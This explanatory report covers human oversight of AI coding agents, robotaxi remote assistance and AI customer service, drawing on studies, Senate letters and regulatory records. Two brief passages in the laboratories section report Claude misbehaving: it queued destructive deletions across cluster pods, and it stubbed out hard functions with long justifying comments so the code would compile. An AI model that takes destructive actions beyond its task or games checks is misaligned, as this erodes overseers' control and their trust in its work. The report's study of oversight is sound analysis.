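An agent that no longer waits for permission finishes more changes, and someone has to decide whether to accept them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, gives figures for two companies. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests each week in which agents wrote all the code.

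The most detailed account of what this does to reviewers is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a customer support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told several hundred engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

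The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI's contribution to this increase is less certain. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a reference. Their main estimate is an increase of about 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Some stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, which could bias the estimates. The shift in authorship is much clearer, with the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made rising from almost nothing to about 90%.

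| At the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 (early 2025) | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 (early 2025) | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. If the percentages and volumes start from the same period, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because there were many more pull requests and a larger share of them skipped human review. Toward the end of the period, the company also began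 approving some changes automatically.

He and colleagues did not find a wave of bugs. *Reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging an AI-made change than to open a new feature. However, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. Faults that show up eight months later, or code that nobody on the team understands any more, would not appear in these measures, so quality could still be declining slowly, although the evidence rules out a sudden collapse.

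*Vibe Coding* cites less reassuring data from many more firms, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The data comes from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. By May 2026 the gains for individual developers had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, and the figures don't establish that AI caused the extra bugs. Still, they suggest that the company He and colleagues studied, which had generous AI budgets and many new projects, may have coped better than most.

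In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI tool closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributions faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership than when they came from core members. For human-only contributions, the pattern was reversed. At the company, by contrast, AI-made changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging, after He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size. The open-source result is more worrying, because a second reader is most useful when a newcomer changes unfamiliar code.

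### Does supervised coding save time?

Pull request counts don't measure the hours people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it and correcting it, but an experiment can. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known such experiment, which METR ran. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

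That result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns tools from February to June 2025. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured times is still useful to know about, because companies often decide how much supervision is worthwhile by asking the people who do it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

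Developers in METR's study no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The study therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away.

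Developers who used agents also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while they waited. If an agent runs for forty minutes and its user spends six of them writing the instruction and reading the result, the task could count as forty minutes or six. The six minutes matter more to a firm deciding how many agents one person can supervise, but only if the user did enough checking in that time.

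In a May survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of three times, while median estimates of the increase in the value of people's work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, gave the lowest figures for value of any group surveyed. AI probably now saves experienced developers time, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much once supervision and review are included.

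### Inside the AI laboratories

Laboratories use their own agents heavily, and Anthropic's staff work in auto mode by default. Anthropic describes one long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand *pods* (the units that run programs on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

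The fullest account of one person supervising many agents also comes from inside Anthropic. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude Code is built on Bun. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a model the company had not yet released, so this is an employee's account of his employer's product.

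Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from the old language into the new one, and had Claude turn the discussion into a written guide. He tested the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. Then he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with around 64 copies of Claude working at the busiest times. In a typical step, one copy wrote code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewing copies saw only the changed lines, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume there was a mistake. Another copy applied their corrections.

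The result added just over a million lines. To read them all in those 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about 64 lines a minute without sleeping. Instead, he monitored the workflows, read samples of their output and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that had caused the fault so that the agents would not repeat it elsewhere. At one point, Claude was making the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

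Sumner merged the code only after Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before and broke afterwards, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A reviewer, human or AI, could easily miss such faults when comparing the two versions side by side. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, provides some outside confirmation that the result works in practice. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

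Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 in computing at list prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Few projects could repeat this, because he had the old program as an exact description of the desired behaviour and a huge set of tests that did not depend on the language it was written in. He had also written the first version, so he knew the code intimately. A team building something new cannot rely on tests in this way, because it has to decide what the program should do as it goes along.

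AI laboratories' own figures still show a lot of human involvement in research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. It used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI said the same month that people had needed to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

Both figures are self-reported and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. OpenAI's figure also leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have failed because nobody stepped in. To "lead" work under supervision could mean that a researcher checked every result or only glanced at a summary, and both cases count equally toward the percentage.

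## How do people help driverless taxis and trucks?

People help driverless taxis and trucks mainly by answering questions. When the software cannot interpret a situation with confidence, it sends a request to a distant office, where someone replies with information or advice. The software keeps control of the steering, brakes and accelerator throughout. This is called *remote assistance*, and it is a form of escalation. The advice has to be right while the vehicle is on the road, because nobody can undo a turn into the wrong lane the way a programmer can reject a faulty code change before it reaches a customer.

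Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares remote assistance to the work of a dispatcher, who gives a human trucker information but does not touch the wheel. The software on Aurora's driverless trucks follows a remote assistant's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

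### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, comes to a fallen tree that blocks its lane. The software stops the car and sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to a free worker with a certificate for that kind of question. (Waymo calls these workers "agents", a word that usually means the software in discussions of AI.)

While the worker looks at the scene, the software keeps searching for a solution. If the obstacle is a delivery van that drives off, for example, the car can continue without an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies.

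The remote assistant needs a view of the street. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, assistants get pictures and sound from the vehicle, along with the software's planned action. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, they get only data from the outside cameras and sensors. The assistant may answer a factual question, approve the software's proposed route, or suggest a different one, such as a path around the tree. Motional gives the example of two lane changes in a row to get past a jammed pick-up area.

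The software then checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo describes a case in which an assistant suggested a route and the software waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. Waymo says the wait for advice averages "a matter of seconds", including the assistant's thinking time. After helping a car, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

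This design avoids one of the problems Bainbridge described, because Waymo's assistants do not have to watch an uneventful screen for hours. They still face another, because they see each street for the first time when the request arrives and have a few seconds to understand it.

Requests range from trivial ones, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, to those that follow a crash. After a Waymo taxi hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The student reported minor injuries. Waymo reserves the most complex work, including dealing with police and arranging towing, for a senior team in the United States.

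### Remote driving and safety monitors

In *remote driving*, a distant person directly controls the vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said it allows this. Tesla's letter describes it as a last resort after every other remedy has failed. Assistants can first try smaller commands, such as nudging the car a short distance, rebooting its systems or changing its destination. They can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. (Elsewhere the letter says that the car must be stationary.)

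Tesla uses remote drivers because they can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or a firefighter. But remote driving makes network delay matter much more. A car at 10 mph travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds, so if the video arrives that late, the remote driver is steering based on where the car used to be.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. However, it has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move from a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. The tool seems closer to remote driving than to answering a question, since a person would decide when the car moves, but its speed and steering limits make it much less flexible than Tesla's.

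A safety monitor sits in the car and can brake without any network delay, but she has to notice the danger herself. This safeguard fails when she stops watching, as it did in Uber's fatal crash of 2018. A remote assistant cannot do this job, because a collision would be over before she had read the car's request for help. Waymo says its requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which the software handles alone.

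California's figures for test cars give some idea of how often a person behind the wheel takes over. In 2025, Waymo's test cars drove about 19,200 miles per takeover, Zoox's about 60,700 and Nuro's 646, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026). Consumer Watchdog campaigns against the industry, but it took the numbers from state records. The numbers are a poor basis for ranking the companies because each may test on different roads and leave different kinds of problems to its drivers.

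### The replies to Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the seven companies 14 questions on February 3, 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, presents his findings and also draws on follow-up correspondence.

| Company | Remote driving | Where the assistants work | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
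| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but has an unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | Only a worst case, 333 ms |

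None of the seven companies disclosed how often people intervene. Tesla omitted the question from its letter, which ends with a general statement that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether Motional's cars need less help overall.

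Waymo gave the fullest defense, saying that the raw number of requests didn't matter because most resolve themselves, and that requests per mile had fallen substantially as the software improved. It also called the figures trade secrets.

Markey's office takes the refusals as a sign that the companies may be hiding how much their cars depend on people. That is possible, but Waymo is right that a count of requests would be hard to interpret. A car that requests help whenever it is slightly uncertain could be safer than one that rarely does. Markey anticipated this problem and also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's plan. Waymo did not answer that question, though it could have done so without giving a raw count. A regulator would also want to know how often the advice was wrong, but none of the letters gives an error rate.

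The senator's report treats the variation in delays as a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. When a car has stopped to wait for advice, an extra tenth of a second matters little because a person needs seconds to look and answer. The delay would matter more for Tesla's remote drivers, but Tesla did not give a figure.

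Waymo is also the only one of the seven with staff overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license, a clean record and training in American road rules. Markey's office objects that they have not passed a US driving test and that foreign offices add security risks. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

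Waymo replied that network routes affect delay more than physical distance does, noting that its two American offices are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. But its own figures show a longer delay from abroad. The objection about road rules seems stronger than the one about delay, since an assistant who judges whether a lane is closed or a signal is active needs to know what American signs and lights mean. Training could teach this, but outsiders have no test results for judging that training.

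In the only outside check so far, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program in 2025, visited one of its sites, and confirmed that the program followed an industry guideline on remote assistance. Aurora says it led the work on the guideline's definitions. Such an audit can usefully confirm that training and procedures exist, but it doesn't measure how often remote assistants give the right answer.

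### How much help can each ride get?

Waymo published enough figures to calculate an upper limit. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and over 400,000 rides a week.

- 70 people × 168 hours in a week = 11,760 hours of staff time
- 11,760 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 400,000 rides = about 106 seconds per ride

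The true average must be lower, because this calculation counts all of the assistants' time on duty as help with rides. Assistants aren't working on a request every second, and they also help cars on empty trips.

The limit of 70 people is too low for them to be secretly driving the cars. A four-mile ride at 20 mph takes 12 minutes, so driving 400,000 such rides a week remotely would require about 480 people on duty at all times, not counting the driving between rides. Seventy people also couldn't give each ride their undivided attention.

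But the calculation doesn't show how often cars need help. An average of 106 seconds could mean three short questions on every ride, or one session of almost 18 minutes on every tenth ride. The average also hides differences between quiet and busy times. Time is a poor guide to the importance of the help, too, since a one-word answer can send a car past a school bus.

By September 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If it still had 70 assistants on duty, the limit would fall to about 85 seconds of assistant time per ride, but Waymo does not seem to have published a newer staffing figure.

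State records now provide some of the information missing from the letters. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in California from July to September. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. Waymo told Markey that it expected requests per mile to keep falling quickly. These two quarters do not support that, but they are a short period, and the stops in the state records may not be the same thing as the requests Waymo described.

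The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires companies to report "stoppage events", which it defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. If Hubbard's figure counts these events, it leaves out every question answered within two minutes, and the total number of requests could be many times higher.

Even so, it works out to one stop about every 206 miles, nearly a hundred times as often as drivers took over Waymo's test cars in 2025. The two figures are compatible because a test driver usually takes over when she thinks the car is about to do something wrong, while a remote stop happens when the software can't continue by itself. Waymo's cars seem to get stuck far more often than they alarm their test drivers.

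### A wrong answer at a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, came toward a school bus stopped on the other side of a four-lane road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

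A driverless taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. After three cars passed the bus, the taxi's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this account in March.

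All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites the Austin case as evidence against this. The assurance clearly doesn't hold for all advice, but the software can detect some kinds of dangerous advice much better than others.

In Waymo's example of the cyclist, the sensors detected a moving person whose path conflicted with the suggested route, so the software had its own evidence and could hold back. In Austin, the lane ahead was clear and the software had requested help with a fact it couldn't reliably determine, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The law makes drivers wait because a child might run out from behind the bus. Sensors may not detect that child until it is too late to stop, so a check for obstacles can't replace a correct answer about the signals.

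A mistaken "no" was also much more dangerous than a mistaken "yes", because it could have killed a child rather than kept an empty taxi waiting for a minute. A company could require a second person to confirm any "no" to this question, or program the car to wait whenever its cameras detect what might be a stop arm. Either safeguard would cause some needless delays near parked buses, but that seems acceptable given the danger.

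Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither is a likely explanation. Waymo's American offices, one of which is in Michigan, have a typical delay of 150 milliseconds, and the bus still had its stop arms out when the taxi passed. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the picture or answered too quickly. In its letter to Markey, dated five weeks after the incident, Waymo did not say which. It also declined to describe any crashes or near-misses to which remote assistance had contributed, on the grounds that the information was confidential.

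The Waymo taxi did no worse than the five human drivers who passed the same bus, but its case was one of several. Austin's school district had reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB describes wrong remote advice only in the January 12 case, and the others may have had different causes. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency later began looking into another case, from March 25.

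Remote assistance also doesn't help when the software is confident but wrong. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). If a car's software mistakes a construction zone for an open road, nothing prompts the car to request help.

### Stopping when no answer comes

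If nobody answers, the vehicle is supposed to stop safely on its own. Engineers call this stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. Aurora's trucks, for example, would pull off the freeway. Motional's cars make a controlled stop if they lose their connection, and the company can send somebody to collect them. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. A stopped vehicle can also be a hazard, especially a truck beside fast traffic with no driver to set out warning triangles. Land Line reports that federal regulators recently allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead. Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 by 2030, so these stops could become common.

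On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

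At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, in a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

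The safe-stop fallback did not solve the problem because the cars had not lost their connection. They were waiting for an answer, some of them at the intersections where they had stopped. The requests also had a common cause, so the average number of assistants on duty was a poor guide to the number needed. If all 829 cars had sent a question at once to the 70 assistants Waymo reported two months later, each assistant would have had about 12 to answer. At 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes, and it might have reached another dark signal a few blocks later.

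Waymo fairly points out that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had nothing to do with dark signals. The 96% figure counts a forty-minute stop the same as a three-minute one if the car eventually drove away. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed the response at the electrical substation where the outage had started.

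Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city warns that its staff were too busy to record everything and that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage.

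Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order. This is hard to do if assistants handle each car separately.

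Waymo has since added an alert for surges in questions about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis out of service when the assistants are overloaded. This more general safeguard would help in any emergency that the company notices early enough, including an earthquake that blocks roads but leaves the traffic lights on.

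Waymo told the regulator that the outage raised no safety issue that needed new rules. San Francisco disagrees and wants companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with the city. The city has the better argument, partly because the fleet may grow quickly. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) cites unnamed sources for a plan to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. San Francisco's dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from the hotline in June 2025, six months before the outage, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

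## How do customer service systems divide work between AI and staff?

Customer service systems divide the work in two main ways. In one, the AI talks to the customer and passes the cases it can't resolve to staff. In the other, the AI drafts a reply, and an employee edits it and decides whether to send it. A company can use both, for example by letting the AI answer questions about delivery times but only draft replies to complaints.

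Figures about AI in customer service are easy to misread, even when they are accurate. A customer who gets no useful answer can close the chat and shop elsewhere, and the company's software may still record the case as resolved.

### From the first message to the handover

When a customer writes to an online shop about a cracked coffee grinder, the software can decide whether to pass her to a staff member based on the topic, its own confidence or her request.

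Topic rules send messages about certain subjects, such as legal threats, suspected fraud or a death in the family, straight to staff. These rules are easy to write and check, but they work only if the software recognizes the subject. It could miss a death in the family if a recently widowed woman writes only "my husband ordered this and I can't get into his account."

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes how it trains employees to use discretion and common sense to recognize vulnerable customers, including people who are ill, bereaved or unsure about money. Staff can offer a longer repayment plan, waive fees or write off a balance. These options help only if the customer reaches an employee or the software detects the same signs. Somebody who has just lost a job may ask only to move a payment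 date, which looks like a routine request.

With confidence routing, the system scores its confidence in each proposed answer and sends low-scoring answers to a person. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did this. If the shop raises the cutoff, fewer wrong answers reach customers, but staff receive more cases that the AI would have handled correctly. The best cutoff depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so it makes sense to require more confidence for refusing a refund than for quoting opening hours.

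A customer can also ask for a person. This is the most useful safeguard of the three because it works even when the AI fails to detect a problem. Klarna's customers could still choose a live employee when the company launched its AI assistant, according to Direct Selling News. But a company controls how easy that option is to find. If it moves the "talk to a person" button from the first screen to the end of a long menu, fewer customers will reach staff and the AI will appear to be resolving more cases.

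When the AI hands a case to an employee, she needs the whole conversation, the order, the reason for the transfer, and a list of anything the AI has already done or promised. That list is the easiest to overlook, but without it she may, for example, repeat a $180 refund the AI has already sent. A short summary saves her from reading forty messages, but if the AI misunderstood the complaint, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. She should be able to see the customer's own words next to it.

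### Drafting a reply for someone else to send

When AI drafts replies for staff, an employee reads every case, so the company saves money only if she works faster or better with the drafts than without them. That depends partly on how long she spends checking them.

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company. The company gave them an AI tool that suggested replies during chats, and they could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it.

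Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers gained about 30%. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The researchers think the tool spread the habits of the best workers, since it had learned from conversations that ended well. Workers with two months' experience and the tool performed about as well as those with six months' experience and no tool.

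Some of the improvement remained when the tool went down, which suggests that workers were learning from the suggestions and not just copying them. This result is more hopeful than one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, probably because these workers still handled ordinary cases themselves.

The study is mostly of historical interest, because the tool used a model from the GPT-3 family, several generations behind current ones. Better drafts from newer models could help experienced workers too, or lead everyone to send them unread. Gaining the most from AI also doesn't make novices as good as experts. In the coding sessions Anthropic studied, novices succeeded less often than users who knew the subject.

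### What counts as a resolved case?

Companies often report the share of cases that AI resolved. The simplest method counts every conversation that never reached a staff member as resolved, even if the customer gave up.

If the online shop has 1,000 chats in a week and the AI closes 700 of them without a handover, the shop can report a resolution rate of 70%. But if only 560 of those customers got what they needed, while 90 left in frustration and 50 accepted a wrong answer, the true rate would be 56%. The shop could estimate the true rate better by asking customers afterwards, reading a random sample of closed chats, and checking whether the same people came back by phone or email.

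Even an accurate rate would overstate how much work the AI has taken over, because the cases it hands to staff are usually harder. Before the shop introduced AI, its employees might have spent their time like this.

| Type of chat | Chats per week | Staff minutes per chat | Total staff minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, now closed by the AI | 700 | 4 | 2,800 |
| Difficult, still handled by staff | 300 | 12 | 3,600 |
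| All chats | 1,000 | 6.4 | 6,400 |

In this invented example, the AI handles 70% of the chats but saves only 44% of the staff time. If a manager cut 70% of the team, the remaining employees would have nearly twice as much work as they could do. The average chat handled by an employee would take 12 minutes instead of 6.4, even though nobody had become slower. Employees would also no longer get easy questions between angry customers.

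Comparisons of satisfaction scores have the same problem. If customers rate the AI and the staff equally, the AI may be doing worse, since it handles the easier cases and should get higher scores.

### Klarna's claims from 2024 to 2026

Klarna published the industry's most widely repeated figures in February 2024, one month after it launched its AI assistant. According to OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction was about the same as with staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

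Both companies had an interest in these numbers. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna was approaching profitability after steep losses and was said to be considering going public. Reports also differed on the assistant's share of chats, which Entrepreneur put at 75%.

The 700 figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the conversations seem to have been short, simple questions. If a full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, 700 employees provide 6.72 million minutes, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Customers used to spend 11 minutes, but that may have included waiting, or employees may have handled several chats at once.

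The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality than the number of conversations, because a customer whose refund never arrives will often write again. But customers who give up don't write again either, so they may account for some of the fall.

The figure also doesn't mean that Klarna dismissed 700 people because of the assistant. Klarna told Entrepreneur that the assistant had no connection with its 2022 layoffs. However, Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that the company had stopped hiring customer service staff, and describes the effect as replacing 700 people. A hiring freeze can shrink a company's staff without dismissals, because people who leave aren't replaced.

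According to Quartz, Klarna said in May 2025 that it was hiring people for customer service again, after service quality had declined and customers had complained. The same month, Klarna told investors that satisfaction had remained steady and that customer service costs had fallen from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, the trade news site CX Dive (2025) reports.

These accounts are hard to reconcile but don't necessarily contradict each other. An average score can hold steady if millions of simple chats go well while a few thousand people with serious problems get poor service. Those people may matter more to a lender because they include customers who dispute a debt or can't pay it. The drop in cost is also not all due to the assistant, which didn't exist for most of the comparison's first year.

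Klarna kept expanding the assistant after returning to hiring, a move that many people took as proof that its experiment had failed. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant did the work of 853 employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. That seems about right, since Klarna had cut back too far on staff, though the AI could handle most of the work it was given.

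The increase from 700 to 853 is about 22%. Klarna's active customers grew by 28% over roughly the same period, according to its results for the end of 2025. The assistant may therefore have done more work mainly because Klarna had more customers, rather than because it had learned to handle a larger share of their problems.

In those results, published in February, Klarna (2026) reported that total headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022 and that revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million, but it gave no figure for customer service. The 49% doesn't measure the share of support work that AI has taken over, because headcount includes engineers, lawyers and marketers and may leave out some people who answer customers. Klarna's annual report mentions quality checks by vendors' teams on how staff treat vulnerable customers, which suggests that outside companies do some of the support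 work.

By early 2026, Klarna was still using AI for much of its customer service and staff for cases that needed judgement. It had not shown how many staff this required, or how often customers who needed a person reached one.

### When a company hides the human work

Klarna openly employed people alongside its assistant, though its figures made the software look better than it was. Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company, falsely told investors that no people worked alongside its AI.

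Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US financial markets regulator, describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked. A driver spoke into the microphone, and software turned the speech into text. A worker abroad, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The software then turned a confirmation into speech, so the driver heard only a computer-generated voice.

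Workers entered every order in this way. In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but people still had to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto also told investors that over 95% of orders needed no intervention. This counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that a worker in the Philippines had entered from start to finish still counted as automated. A restaurant owner might reasonably care about that number, because it shows how often her own employees have to stop their other work to take an order. An investor needs to know how often any worker steps in, because if every order requires a paid worker, the company has to hire more of them as it grows, and its profits will be very different from a software firm's.

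In January 2023, one of Presto's executives complained internally that investors didn't know that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto began to correct its statements only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed human help. A month later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that at most of the others every order needed human help.

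The SEC found that Presto had misled investors while raising money, including about $50 million in connection with its stock market listing. Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, and said it had taken Presto's financial condition into account.

The SEC does not say in its order how much human work Presto Voice required at Presto's largest customer, where the system ran on another company's technology. Presto made the same claim about those restaurants without a detailed understanding of that technology.

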